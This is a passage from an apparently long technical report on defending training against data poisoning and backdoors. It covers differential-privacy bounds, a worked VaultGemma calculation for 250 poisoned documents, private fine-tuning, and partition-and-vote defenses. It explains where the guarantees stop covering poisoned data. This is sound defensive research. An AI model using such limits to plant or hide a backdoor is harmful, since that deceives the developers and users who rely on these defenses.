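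An attacker who wants the model to delete files doesn't need a random string in the output, so the argument has to rest on the trigger. If a developer tried a million random strings on a cleanly trained model and none caused the behavior, that would suggest that fewer than about three in a million random strings cause it in that model. But the attacker may pick a trigger that already tends to cause the behavior in clean models. The set S also has to describe one backdoor that the attacker fixed in advance. If S is instead the set of all models that some phrase causes to delete files, it may well include many clean models, since searches for backdoors often turn up jailbreaks. In that case p₀ is large and the bound is vacuous.

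### The attacker's average success

Ma and colleagues proved that an attacker who makes k changes to the training data can shrink their expected cost (such as the distance from a target model) by a factor of at most e^(kε). This form of the bound requires that the cost is never negative and that δ = 0. The attacker may edit, add or delete examples but must not know the noise drawn during training. The bound limits the average over training runs, so it allows an attack that usually fails and occasionally succeeds completely.

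When δ is above zero, the theorem also requires the cost to have a known maximum, and it can no longer rule out that enough poisoned examples would bring the expected cost to exactly zero, which is impossible when δ = 0. For example, if the cost ranges from 0 to 1 and clean training gives an expected cost of 0.5, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ the bound reaches zero at 109 poisoned examples.

Ma and colleagues tested their attacks on small linear models, with noise added once to the training objective or to the finished model rather than at every training step. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to predict high quality for a poor wine, and changing 100 of 1,598 training examples brought the prediction substantially closer to that goal. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, instead used poisoning to measure how much privacy DP-SGD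 actually provides.

For classifiers, the exact calculation can also certify individual predictions. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) does this with DP-SGD. The developer trains many models on the same data, with fresh random numbers each time, and takes the majority label. Suppose there are two possible labels, 99% of the models agree, and each changed example shifts the result by 0.18 standard deviations, as above. Then changing any 12 examples cannot bring the majority below half. The experiments used small image datasets, and the need to train many models makes the method impractical for a large language model. The paper also reports that the group analysis behind an earlier DP-SGD certificate ignored the fact that more changed examples can shift the sum further, which overstates the protection.

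### Protection that doesn't come from the proof

DP-SGD often stops attacks far larger than its proof covers. Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, added a small patch to some images from one CIFAR-10 class and relabeled them as another class. With half of the class poisoned, the backdoor worked on 98.1% of test images in an undefended model. With 10% poisoned and ε = 2, DP-SGD kept the success rate to 1% or less. Accuracy on clean images was 88.7%, compared with 91.2% for the undefended model.

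Ten percent of a CIFAR-10 class is 500 images. With ε = 2, the group factor for 500 changes is e^1000, a number with 435 digits, so the theorem does not rule out the attack succeeding every time. The defense did work, but this is an experimental result about one kind of attack.

Clipping explains much of this kind of protection. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, noticed that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be longer than those of clean ones and to point in different directions. They varied clipping and noise separately. Clipping without noise gives no differential privacy, but on a dataset of shopping records it cut the success rate of an attack using a single poisoned example from 47% to 9%. On CIFAR-10 it cut the rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost almost half of its accuracy.

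In another test, the attacker added examples with randomly flipped labels, equal to 40% of the clean data. Clipping reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%, but adding noise as well made the result worse. Against a stronger attack designed by Steinhardt and colleagues, clipping didn't help, and a tight limit increased the loss from 17.8% to 21.7%.

Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, go further and argue that differential privacy is not in itself a defense. They trained simple classifiers to tell a handwritten 3 from a 5, adding noise to the training objective without clipping gradients. The attacker replaced five training examples with mislabeled copies of one target image. Their vulnerability score is 0 if the defended model does as well on the target as an ordinary model trained on clean data, and 1 if it does as badly as an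 undefended, poisoned one. The median score was 9 at ε = 2 and 27 at ε = 0.5. Stronger privacy made the score worse because the noise damaged the model's prediction on the target more than the poison did in an undefended model. The noise did the most damage to predictions on the images that were easiest to poison.

When Oprea and Jagielski clipped gradients without adding noise, the median score fell to 0.24 at the best setting. Even at that setting, clipping beat the undefended model in only 60% of cases. They suspect that clipping accounts for much of DP-SGD's success in earlier studies, though they mention others' experiments in which noise also helped. Razmi and colleagues also found that more noise lowered the backdoor's success rate, but it reduced accuracy too. The models and attacks differ so much between these studies that there may be no general answer about whether noise helps.

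This doesn't contradict the theorem of Ma and colleagues, which compares a private model trained on clean data with one trained on poisoned data, whereas Oprea and Jagielski compare a private model with an ordinary one. Their objection matters for a safety case because the theorem can only extend to poisoned data the good behavior that private training produces on clean data. A developer who measures p₀ on ordinary models therefore can't apply the bound to a model trained with noise. If noise makes a model unreliable, the fact that poison can't make it much worse is no reason to deploy it.

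Protection without a proof can also fail against a better attack. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) tested DP-SGD with very little noise against poisoned images designed so that their gradients imitate the one the attacker wants. The attack succeeded 86% of the time. Blending training images four at a time held the success rate to 5%, but the rate rose to 55% when the attacker took the blending into account. Developers who rely on clipping or light noise for protection beyond the proven budget therefore need to test it against attackers who know the defense, just as they would test a filter.

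### Fitting the noise to named sources

DP-SGD adds enough noise to hide the influence of any possible example, whether or not it is in the training data. Xiao and colleagues add only enough to hide the influence of particular parts of the actual data, which the developer chooses in advance. These parts could be the contributions of ten data suppliers. The guarantee, called data-specific indistinguishability, then means that the trained model's distribution is close to the one that training without any single supplier's data would give. If one supplier is malicious, the distribution is therefore close to the one that the other nine suppliers' clean data would give.

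In each round of training, the developer computes the update from the full batch, then recomputes it once per supplier with that supplier's data left out. The differences show how far each supplier has moved the model in that round. An optimization program finds the smallest Gaussian noise that hides all these differences to the required degree, and the developer adds it to the full update. With ten suppliers, the differences lie in at most ten directions, so the noise can be confined to those, whereas DP-SGD has to add noise in every direction, of which a large model may have billions.

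With this method, Xiao and colleagues reached 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, compared with 79.5% for a strong DP-SGD result on the same type of network and 94.6% without noise. Here the named parts were individual training images. The two values of ε don't mean the same thing, because the one for DP-SGD covers every possible change of a single example, while the one for this method covers only the removals that the developer named. In backdoor tests with one malicious supplier, the method also substantially reduced the attack's success rate.

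The method mainly gives up protection against changes outside the named parts. If two of the ten suppliers work together, every dataset that leaves out only one supplier still contains poison. The developer can name pairs as well, but 100 suppliers form 4,950 pairs, and each pair needs its own update in every round. The method also doesn't protect privacy, because the shape of the noise depends on the data.

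That dependence also complicates a claim about poisoning. The proof compares the real model with one whose updates come from clean data but whose noise is calculated from all the data, including the poison, so experiments with entirely clean training don't quite measure the right p₀. Since the method doesn't clip anything, a malicious supplier whose data produces a huge update could also force the developer to add enough noise to ruin the model. Combining the suppliers' updates in a way that resists outliers, as Xiao and colleagues did in their backdoor tests, should limit this. A developer who buys data from a few dozen companies could use the method, but recomputing every update for each of the millions of websites in a pretraining dataset would take far too much computation.

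## Worked example: VaultGemma's guarantee against 250 poisoned documents

VaultGemma is the best available test of these proofs on a language model, because Google used DP-SGD for all of its pretraining and published the settings. The model has about 1 billion parameters and closely follows the design of Google's Gemma 2 models. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

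When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open model pretrained with differential privacy, and no larger one seems to have appeared since. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) write in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* that work on private pretraining has mainly stayed at around 1 billion parameters. Sinha's June 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, still used VaultGemma as the example of differential privacy at production scale.

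| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Unit of protection | one sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Guarantee for one unit | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Training steps (T) | 100,000 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier (σ) | 0.614 |
| Sequences in the dataset | about 12.7 billion |
| Chance that a given sequence is in a batch (q) | about 0.000041, or 1 in 24,500 |

The first five rows come from *VaultGemma*, and the last two follow from dividing 13 trillion tokens by 1,024. At these rates, a given sequence appears in about four of the 100,000 batches. When a poisoned sequence appears, it can cause a large shift in the sum of gradients, up to 1.6 standard deviations of the noise. The guarantee therefore holds mostly because the sequence is absent from nearly every batch.

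### The generic bound ends at twelve sequences

Google designed VaultGemma's guarantee for privacy and has not published a poisoning calculation. The calculations below are independent and use Google's settings. The first substitutes ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ into the group privacy formula.

| Poisoned sequences (k) | Factor e^(kε) | Added term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 22,000 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
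| 10 | 490 million | 0.008 |
| 12 | 26 billion | 0.46 |
| 13 | 200 billion | above 1 |
| 411 | about 10³⁵⁷ | above 1 |

If clean training would produce a certain kind of bad model 1% of the time, one poisoned sequence can raise that to at most 7.4%. With five poisoned sequences, the bound is useful only for outcomes that are already very unlikely. The probability of a one-in-a-million outcome could rise to as much as 2.2%. With 13 or more, the bound is vacuous.

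The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment fill at least 411 sequences, or about 660 if they are scattered through the data. Twelve sequences correspond to only four or five of these documents when scattered. A document of the same length that appears seven times in the training mixture, the most that Google's sampling allows, would touch about 18 sequences, so the generic bound doesn't cover even one document repeated that often.

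### A closer estimate

The generic formula is pessimistic, as the exact calculation for DP-SGD showed, so a fair assessment needs a method that accounts for how the model was trained. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Bu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) offers a convenient one, which describes a guarantee with a single number, μ. The number is the distance between the centers of two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The curve centered on 0 represents training on clean data, and the curve centered on μ represents training on data that contains the poison. The guarantee means that telling clean training from poisoned training is at least as hard as telling which curve a single reading came from. When μ is near 0, the curves almost coincide, and the poison can barely change the probability of any training result. When μ is 5 or more, the curves hardly overlap, so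 the guarantee places little limit on the poison's effect.

Many small influences add up to something close to a bell curve, so Bu and colleagues can approximate a long training run with a short formula. For k poisoned sequences, a rough version is

μ ≈ k · q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

With VaultGemma's settings, 1/σ² is 2.65 and e^2.65 is 14.15. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 100,000 steps gives 1.315 million, whose square root is 1,147. Multiplying by q gives a μ of about 0.047 for one sequence. The next table applies this μ to an outcome that clean training produces 1% of the time.

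| Poisoned sequences | μ | Estimated limit | Generic bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 1.1% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.2% | above 100% |
| 20 | 0.94 | 8% | above 100% |
| 50 | 2.3 | 50% | above 100% |
| 411 | 19 | almost 100% | above 100% |

On this estimate, the training procedure offers some protection against 20 poisoned sequences, which is much better than the generic bound, but none against 411.

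The estimate is an unproven approximation that understates how much rare events can reveal. At VaultGemma's δ, a μ of 0.047 would correspond to an ε of about 0.26, whereas the ε proven by Google's accountant is 2.0. The approximation works best when many steps each reveal very little. Here a sequence appears in only about four batches, and with so little noise a single unlucky batch can reveal a lot. The approximation is even less reliable for 411 sequences, so the figure of 19 may be far from the true value.

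A worst case from Ganesh settles the question without the approximation. The model has one parameter. Clean examples have no effect on it, and every poisoned example pushes it in the same direction, by the most that clipping allows, at every step. With VaultGemma's settings, 411 poisoned sequences would give about 1,680 pushes over the whole run. The accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 194 pushes, so the poison would shift the final parameter by 8.6 standard deviations. An outcome that occurs in one in a trillion clean runs, such as the parameter ending above a certain value, would occur in about 94% of poisoned runs.

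VaultGemma's guarantee relies only on random batches, clipping and noise. The example includes all three, so any proof that uses nothing else must also hold for the example, even though no real language model behaves this way. Better accounting therefore can't extend the guarantee to 411 sequences, even for an attacker who sees only the finished model.

### No guarantee is not the same as a successful attack

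An attack with 250 poisoned documents might still fail to plant a backdoor in VaultGemma. Souly and colleagues used ordinary training, without the noise that DP-SGD adds. In a real model, the gradients of poisoned text change direction as training proceeds, and clean text may reverse their effect on the parameters. DP-SGD has also stopped backdoor attacks on image models that used far more poisoned examples than its proof could cover.

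In its published evaluations, Google tested VaultGemma for memorized training text, not backdoors. It found no memorization, though other researchers dispute that result. Repeating the 250-document experiment with VaultGemma's training recipe would be worthwhile, but a failed attack would not prove that the recipe prevents backdoors.

### The guarantee that 411 sequences would need

Suppose a developer wants 411 poisoned sequences to multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 10, apart from a tiny added term. Under the generic formula, 411 × ε can be at most 2.3, so ε can be at most about 0.0056, or 0.0035 for 660 scattered sequences. Just keeping the added term below 1 for 411 sequences requires ε under 0.05 at VaultGemma's δ.

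The approximation of Bu and colleagues gives a slightly easier target. If all 411 sequences together have a μ of 1, the chance of an outcome can rise from 1% under clean training to about 9%. To keep the total at 1, each sequence can have a μ of at most 0.0024, equivalent to an ε of roughly 0.012. With the same data, batches and number of steps, the noise multiplier would have to rise almost ninefold, from 0.614 to about 5.4.

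A larger batch reduces the relative noise only up to a point. Doubling the batch also doubles the chance that it contains a given poisoned sequence, so the developer eventually has to double the noise to keep the same guarantee. Beyond that point, the developer can reduce the relative noise only by training for fewer steps or by collecting more data so that each sequence is rarer. By the same approximation, protecting against 411 sequences with no more relative noise than VaultGemma had would take about 120 trillion tokens, nine times its dataset, and batches more than three times as large. Nine times as much web text would probably also contain more poison.

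### What VaultGemma's guarantee already costs

Even ε = 2 greatly reduces the model's capability. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of similar size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
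| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 | 25 |
| TriviaQA (trivia, no options given) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 | about 0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 | about 25 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 | about 25 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 | 50 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not reported | 33 |
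| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 | 50 |

VaultGemma scores lower than Gemma 3 on every test, and higher than GPT-2 on only three of the six tests reported for both. Google compares its quality to that of models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier. VaultGemma scores barely above chance on the harder science questions.

Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap. Gemma 3 is a newer family, while VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 recipe with shorter sequences. A model with the same design and data as VaultGemma, but trained without differential privacy, would be a better comparison. Still, VaultGemma had far more training than its size would normally justify. It processed about 53 trillion tokens in 100,000 steps, roughly four passes over its data.

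A common rule for training models without differential privacy is 20 tokens per parameter, but VaultGemma used about 53,000. By the usual estimate of training compute, the same amount could have trained a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens without differential privacy.

### Scaling laws for private training

Google chose this lopsided design on purpose. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out how to divide a computing budget between model size, batch size and number of steps for private training. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and 18 noise levels.

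To avoid running a separate experiment for every ε, they focused on the noise-batch ratio, which is the amount of noise in the average gradient of a batch. They assumed that how well a model learns depends mostly on this ratio, the model's size and the number of training steps. They could then measure the effect of noise with batches of 1,024 and use a privacy accountant to calculate which larger batch sizes and values of ε would give the same ratio.

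Private training works best with much smaller models and much larger batches than ordinary training. With a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for an ordinary model. The best configuration needed 5 to 100 times less computation than the alternatives tested. Google adapted the scaling laws for VaultGemma, which is larger than the models in the original experiments and of a different type, and its final training loss was within 1% of the prediction.

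More computation eventually stops lowering the loss. With 100 million training sequences and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found that the loss levels off at about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. To lower it further, the developer needs more data or a weaker guarantee. A developer trying to protect against 411 sequences would meet the same obstacle when larger batches stop reducing the relative noise.

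Weakening the guarantee does not necessarily make private training behave like ordinary training. Even at ε = 1,000, which is useless in practice as a privacy guarantee, the best ratio of training tokens to parameters behaved more like the ratio at ε = 1 than like that of ordinary training. A developer can therefore accept most of the drawbacks of private training and get almost no provable protection. For a billion-parameter model, McKenna and colleagues suggest data from a billion people, ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. That ε would be far too large to give a useful bound on the influence of even a few poisoned units.

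### Why rare facts suffer most

VaultGemma loses a larger share of its score on TriviaQA than on any other test. Trivia questions often depend on facts that appear in few places, and differential privacy suppresses such facts. According to Google's announcement of VaultGemma, the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but it can generally learn one that occurs in many.

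Differential privacy limits the influence of true and poisoned data equally. Suppose the name of a small town's first mayor appears in 411 sequences, and those sequences can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 10. One such outcome is that the model knows the name. If a model that had never seen the sequences would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of knowing it, the real model has at most about a 1% chance. Any proof that 411 sequences can't teach the model a backdoor, if it applies equally to every sequence and every outcome, also proves that 411 sequences can't teach it an otherwise unguessable fact. Better algorithms can reduce the noise, but they can't make such a guarantee rule out backdoors without also ruling out these facts.

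A developer could partly avoid this limitation by treating some sources differently, for example by pretraining with differential privacy on web text and then continuing with ordinary training on a trusted encyclopedia. The second stage doesn't use the web text, so the guarantee against web poison would still hold, and the model could learn rare facts from the encyclopedia. This approach depends on nobody having poisoned the encyclopedia.

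Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured the effect on factual accuracy. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. Another language model split each generated article into individual claims and checked them against the real one. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the checker accepted.

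| Subject of the articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and models, mostly after 2020 | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science topics, articles created after 2020 | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma was less accurate than the ordinary Gemma models on all three sets. On the science articles it did no better than GPT-2 XL, even though GPT-2 predates those articles and VaultGemma had probably trained on them. Some of the scientific concepts are older than the articles, which may have helped GPT-2. The checker is also imperfect, and in a separate test its judgments often differed from those of human annotators, though both sets of judgments showed that private training increased false claims.

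Ramesh and colleagues found that when privately trained models fail to learn a fact, they tend to make up an answer rather than say they don't know. In their fine-tuning experiments, the noise added for privacy spread the probability of the next word over more candidates, including wrong ones. The private models often had better perplexity than ordinary ones even though they made more false claims, so a developer has to test factual accuracy directly.

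They also tested how often a fact has to appear before a model learns it. They invented facts such as the capital of a fictional country and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes, with each fact appearing between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even those it had seen 900 times. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, and its thresholds don't carry over to VaultGemma, which was trained on vastly more data with larger batches. But the model needed more repetition when there was more noise, as the mathematics predicts, which gives some reason to think that a small number of poisoned documents would have trouble influencing a model trained with noise.

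### Private training after ordinary pretraining

Pretraining the model in the ordinary way and applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning takes less compute. When Ramesh and colleagues did this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, it kept its existing knowledge but learned new facts poorly. On the AI articles, accuracy was 32.9% before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after private fine-tuning at ε = 8.

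Post-training usually aims to change how a model behaves rather than to teach it facts, so this may be an acceptable tradeoff. The guarantee then covers only the post-training data, but that data is still a plausible route for an attack if the developer trains on users' feedback or buys examples from contractors.

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and a program checks them against a reference answer. Training makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. The unit of protection is a whole problem with its reference answer, so Zhao and colleagues combine the gradients from all eight answers before clipping. Generating more answers therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee.

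The model has 1.5 billion parameters and was trained at ε = 8. The next table shows its accuracy before and after training, with the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning for comparison.

| Test | Before | After private training | Private gain | Ordinary gain | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 49.1% | 51.6% | 2.5 points | 3.0 points | 85% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 70.7% | 74.3% | 3.6 points | 4.0 points | 90% |
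| CommonsenseQA | 66.8% | 71.5% | 4.7 points | 10.5 points | 45% |

A control that kept the noise and clipping but removed the reward signal stayed close to the starting accuracy, so the gains come from the rewards. Reducing ε to 1 lowered accuracy on MATH by at most 1.2 points. The high shares on the two mathematics tests are less impressive because ordinary training improved this small model by only three or four points. Private training captured less than half of the improvement on CommonsenseQA, where there was more to learn. The comparison runs for the mathematics tests also used different settings, so those percentages are approximate.

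This guarantee is a weak defense against poisoning. With about 7,000 training problems, Zhao and colleagues set δ at roughly 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. At ε = 8, the group formula gives an added term of 0.04 for two poisoned problems and is vacuous for three. Replacing one problem and adding another counts as three changes, so even that makes the formula vacuous. At ε = 1, it becomes vacuous at 12. Ganesh's worst case shows that better accounting could not greatly improve these bounds. With the MATH settings, 50 poisoned problems could shift a parameter by 13 standard deviations of the noise.

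Jiang and colleagues get a much stronger guarantee by protecting only part of each training example. They study direct preference optimization, in which each example contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response a person preferred. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other. Their method, PrivDPO, protects only the label. Swapping the label changes an example's gradient along a single direction, which depends only on the text, so randomness along that direction is enough to hide the label. PrivDPO produces this randomness by multiplying each example's training loss by a random number that averages 1.

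On a dataset of 161,000 comparisons from Anthropic, three models of about 3 billion parameters trained with ε = 1 favored the response that people preferred between 59.8% and 64.9% of the time, within three points of ordinary training. The method also worked on a model with 32 billion parameters at ε = 0.5, and the extra training time was negligible. Standard DP-SGD, which also protects the text, did badly on the same task. At ε = 16, one of the 3-billion-parameter models reached only 55%, compared with 64% for ordinary training and 50% for random guessing, and training took six times as long.

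A label guarantee applies to attackers who can only vote, such as users who click on the worse response. PrivDPO has no δ, so its bound can stay useful for any number of flipped labels if the outcome would be unlikely enough without them. At ε = 0.5, 10 flipped labels can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about 148, and 20 can multiply it by at most about 22,000. But planting a backdoor normally requires control over the text that contains the trigger, and the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who can write the prompts or candidate responses.

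## Limiting influence by splitting the data and voting

Voting limits an attacker's influence without adding noise to training. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), a defense by Levine and Feizi, splits the training data into pieces called shards and trains one model on each. The email filter with five models was a small example of DPA.

### The algorithm and the proof

With m shards, DPA works as follows:

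1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a number that depends only on the example's content, and use it to put the example in one of the m shards. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by m and take the remainder.
2. Train one model on each shard, using a procedure that always turns the same shard into the same model.
3. Run all m models on a new input and output the most common label. If two labels tie, a fixed rule picks one, such as the label that comes first in a list.

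Training is normally random, so retraining on an untouched shard could change that shard's vote. To prevent this in step 2, Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each shard before training and use the shard's number as the random seed.

Suppose an attacker inserts or deletes k examples. Each one belongs to exactly one shard, so at least m − k shards stay the same and produce the same models, and at most k votes can change. In the worst case, all k votes go from the winner to the runner-up, and each switch shrinks the lead by two because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one. If the lead is at least 2k + 1, the winner therefore stays the same after any k changes. A lead of exactly 2k can shrink to a tie, and then the winner stays the same only if the tie-breaking rule favors it.

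If 150 of the models trained on 250 shards vote for one label, 60 for another and 40 for the rest, the first label leads by 90 votes. After 44 changes, the vote is at worst 106 to 104, and after 45 it is at worst 105 to 105. The certified radius is 45 if the first label wins ties and 44 if it doesn't. Even a unanimous vote of 250 models has a radius of at most 125.

The developer can use this theorem even if the training data is already poisoned. Suppose the vote is 150 to 60 and the attacker inserted at most 44 documents before training. Removing them would change at most 44 documents, so training without them would have given the same answer. This holds even for an input that contains a trigger, as long as the developer counts the votes on that exact input. If the answer is wrong, the poison didn't cause the error. A bound from differential privacy is harder to use because it depends on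 an estimate of how often training on clean data would go wrong.

### Keeping the shards separate

The proof requires that no example affect which shard another example is assigned to, and the hash ensures this. If a developer instead sorted the documents alphabetically and assigned them to the shards in turn, inserting one document near the start of the alphabet would move every later document to the next shard and change almost every model.

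Shared preprocessing can cause the same problem less visibly. Levine and Feizi noticed that their borrowed training code rescaled images using averages from the whole training set, so each image slightly affected every model. They fixed this by computing the averages separately for each shard. For a language model, a tokenizer or quality filter trained on the whole corpus would break the proof in the same way.

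An edit counts as two changes because the new version usually has a different hash and lands in another shard. If the developer hashed something that an edit doesn't change, such as the page's web address, each edit could change only one vote. Hashing the website's name would put all its pages in one shard, so the guarantee would cover a number of changed websites instead of changed pages.

Length and repetition matter less than they do for DP-SGD. The certificate holds even if one poisoned document completely controls its shard's vote, so a very long document does no more damage than a short one. Exact copies have the same hash and go to the same shard, so seven copies can change only one vote.

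### How much data each model needs

Levine and Feizi tested DPA on MNIST (60,000 small images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes. The median radius in the table is the largest number of insertions and deletions at which at least half of all test images are correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Shards | Images per shard | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median radius |
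|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Half of the MNIST images withstand more than 500 changes, mainly because digits are much easier to learn than CIFAR-10 photographs. MNIST is only slightly larger than CIFAR-10, and both have ten classes. A model trained on just 20 digits is right about half the time, and because the wrong votes are spread over nine other labels, 3,000 such models together reach 93.4% accuracy. A model trained on 50 CIFAR-10 photographs is right only 23% of the time, and too many of the votes go to wrong labels. Even the 50-shard version is far less accurate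 than ordinary CIFAR-10 models, which exceed 90%.

Adding shards raises the largest possible radius, which is half the number of shards, but it also leaves each model with less data and usually shrinks the winning class's share of the vote. On MNIST, the benefit of more votes outweighs these drawbacks, but on CIFAR-10, going from 50 shards to 250 lowers accuracy by 14 points and also lowers the median radius.

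The variant for label changes supports this explanation. It splits only the labels and lets every model use visual features learned from the whole set of unlabeled images. With 50 labeled CIFAR-10 images per shard, average accuracy rises from 23.2% to 75.8%, and the median radius is 392 label changes. A developer who trusts the pretraining data could similarly pretrain a language model once and split only the fine-tuning data.

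### Overlapping shards, random samples and run-offs

DPA's certificate assumes that every poisoned example moves a vote from the winner to the runner-up. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) weakens this assumption with a method called Finite Aggregation, which cuts the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to d models instead of one. Each model still trains on as much data as in DPA, but there are d times as many models.

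A poisoned example can now affect d votes, but the developer can check how those models vote. Suppose d is 32, and of the 32 models that use a certain piece, 20 vote for the winner, 8 for the runner-up and 4 for other labels. Poison in that piece can shrink the lead by at most 2 × 20 + 4 = 44 votes, because the 8 models already voting for the runner-up can't reduce it further. Under the DPA assumption, the limit would be 2 × 32 = 64.

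The next table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10. The last three columns show certified accuracy for budgets of 10, 20 and 50 insertions or deletions.

| Method | Models | Accuracy without poison | 10 changes | 20 changes | 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, 1/50 of the data per model | 50 | 70.2% | 46.4% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Finite Aggregation, same share | 1,600 | 70.4% | 50.3% | 19.9% | 0% |
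| DPA, 1/250 of the data per model | 250 | 55.8% | 44.3% | 34.0% | 13.6% |
| Finite Aggregation, same share | 4,000 | 55.9% | 46.5% | 37.6% | 15.8% |

Wang and colleagues report gains of at most 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on traffic signs, each with 32 times as many models. A language model developer would rarely find that much extra training worthwhile for a few points.

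Bagging, an older technique, trains each model on its own random sample of the data, so the samples can overlap. Its certificates are probabilistic because the developer can train models on only some of the possible samples and has to estimate how the rest would vote. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report that bagging-type defenses have certified accuracy below 40% with 10 poisoned examples and below 25% with 20, compared with 46% and 34% for the better DPA setting in each case. The probabilistic certificates also have a 0.1% error rate, and these errors accumulate as a deployed model makes more predictions, whereas DPA certificates are never wrong by chance.

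A run-off election changes only the way the developer counts votes. The models first vote among all the labels, then between the two labels with the most votes. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, this increases the certified budgets of both DPA and Finite Aggregation. Another variant, Temporal Aggregation, splits the data by collection date and protects against attacks that start too late or don't last long enough. It could suit a web crawl if the developer can trust the dates.

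### A larger test

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* also tests DPA on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. Training many full-sized networks would take a lot of computation, so the experiments use narrower ones. Computation grows roughly with the square of a network's width, so m networks, each with its width divided by √m, together need about as much computation as one full-width network.

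| Shards | Accuracy | Correct label among 100 guesses | Training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 14 seconds | 0 |
| 3 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 27 seconds | 1 |
| 7 | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3.0 hours | 45 seconds | 3 |
| 16 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 78 seconds | 8 |

Training is faster than for the single model, but accuracy is poor. With 16 shards, accuracy falls by about two-thirds, and the guarantee covers at most eight changes among 1.28 million images. Little of this loss comes from using narrower networks. A single half-width network trained on all the data still scores 50.7%, while four such networks, each trained on a quarter of the data, score 32.1% by voting. The loss is much smaller on an easier task, such as including the correct label among 100 guesses.

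The study recommends estimating how many examples a model needs to reach acceptable accuracy, then dividing the size of the dataset by that number to get the approximate maximum number of shards. Before training the full ensemble, the developer can check the estimate with little compute by training a single model on a small part of the data.

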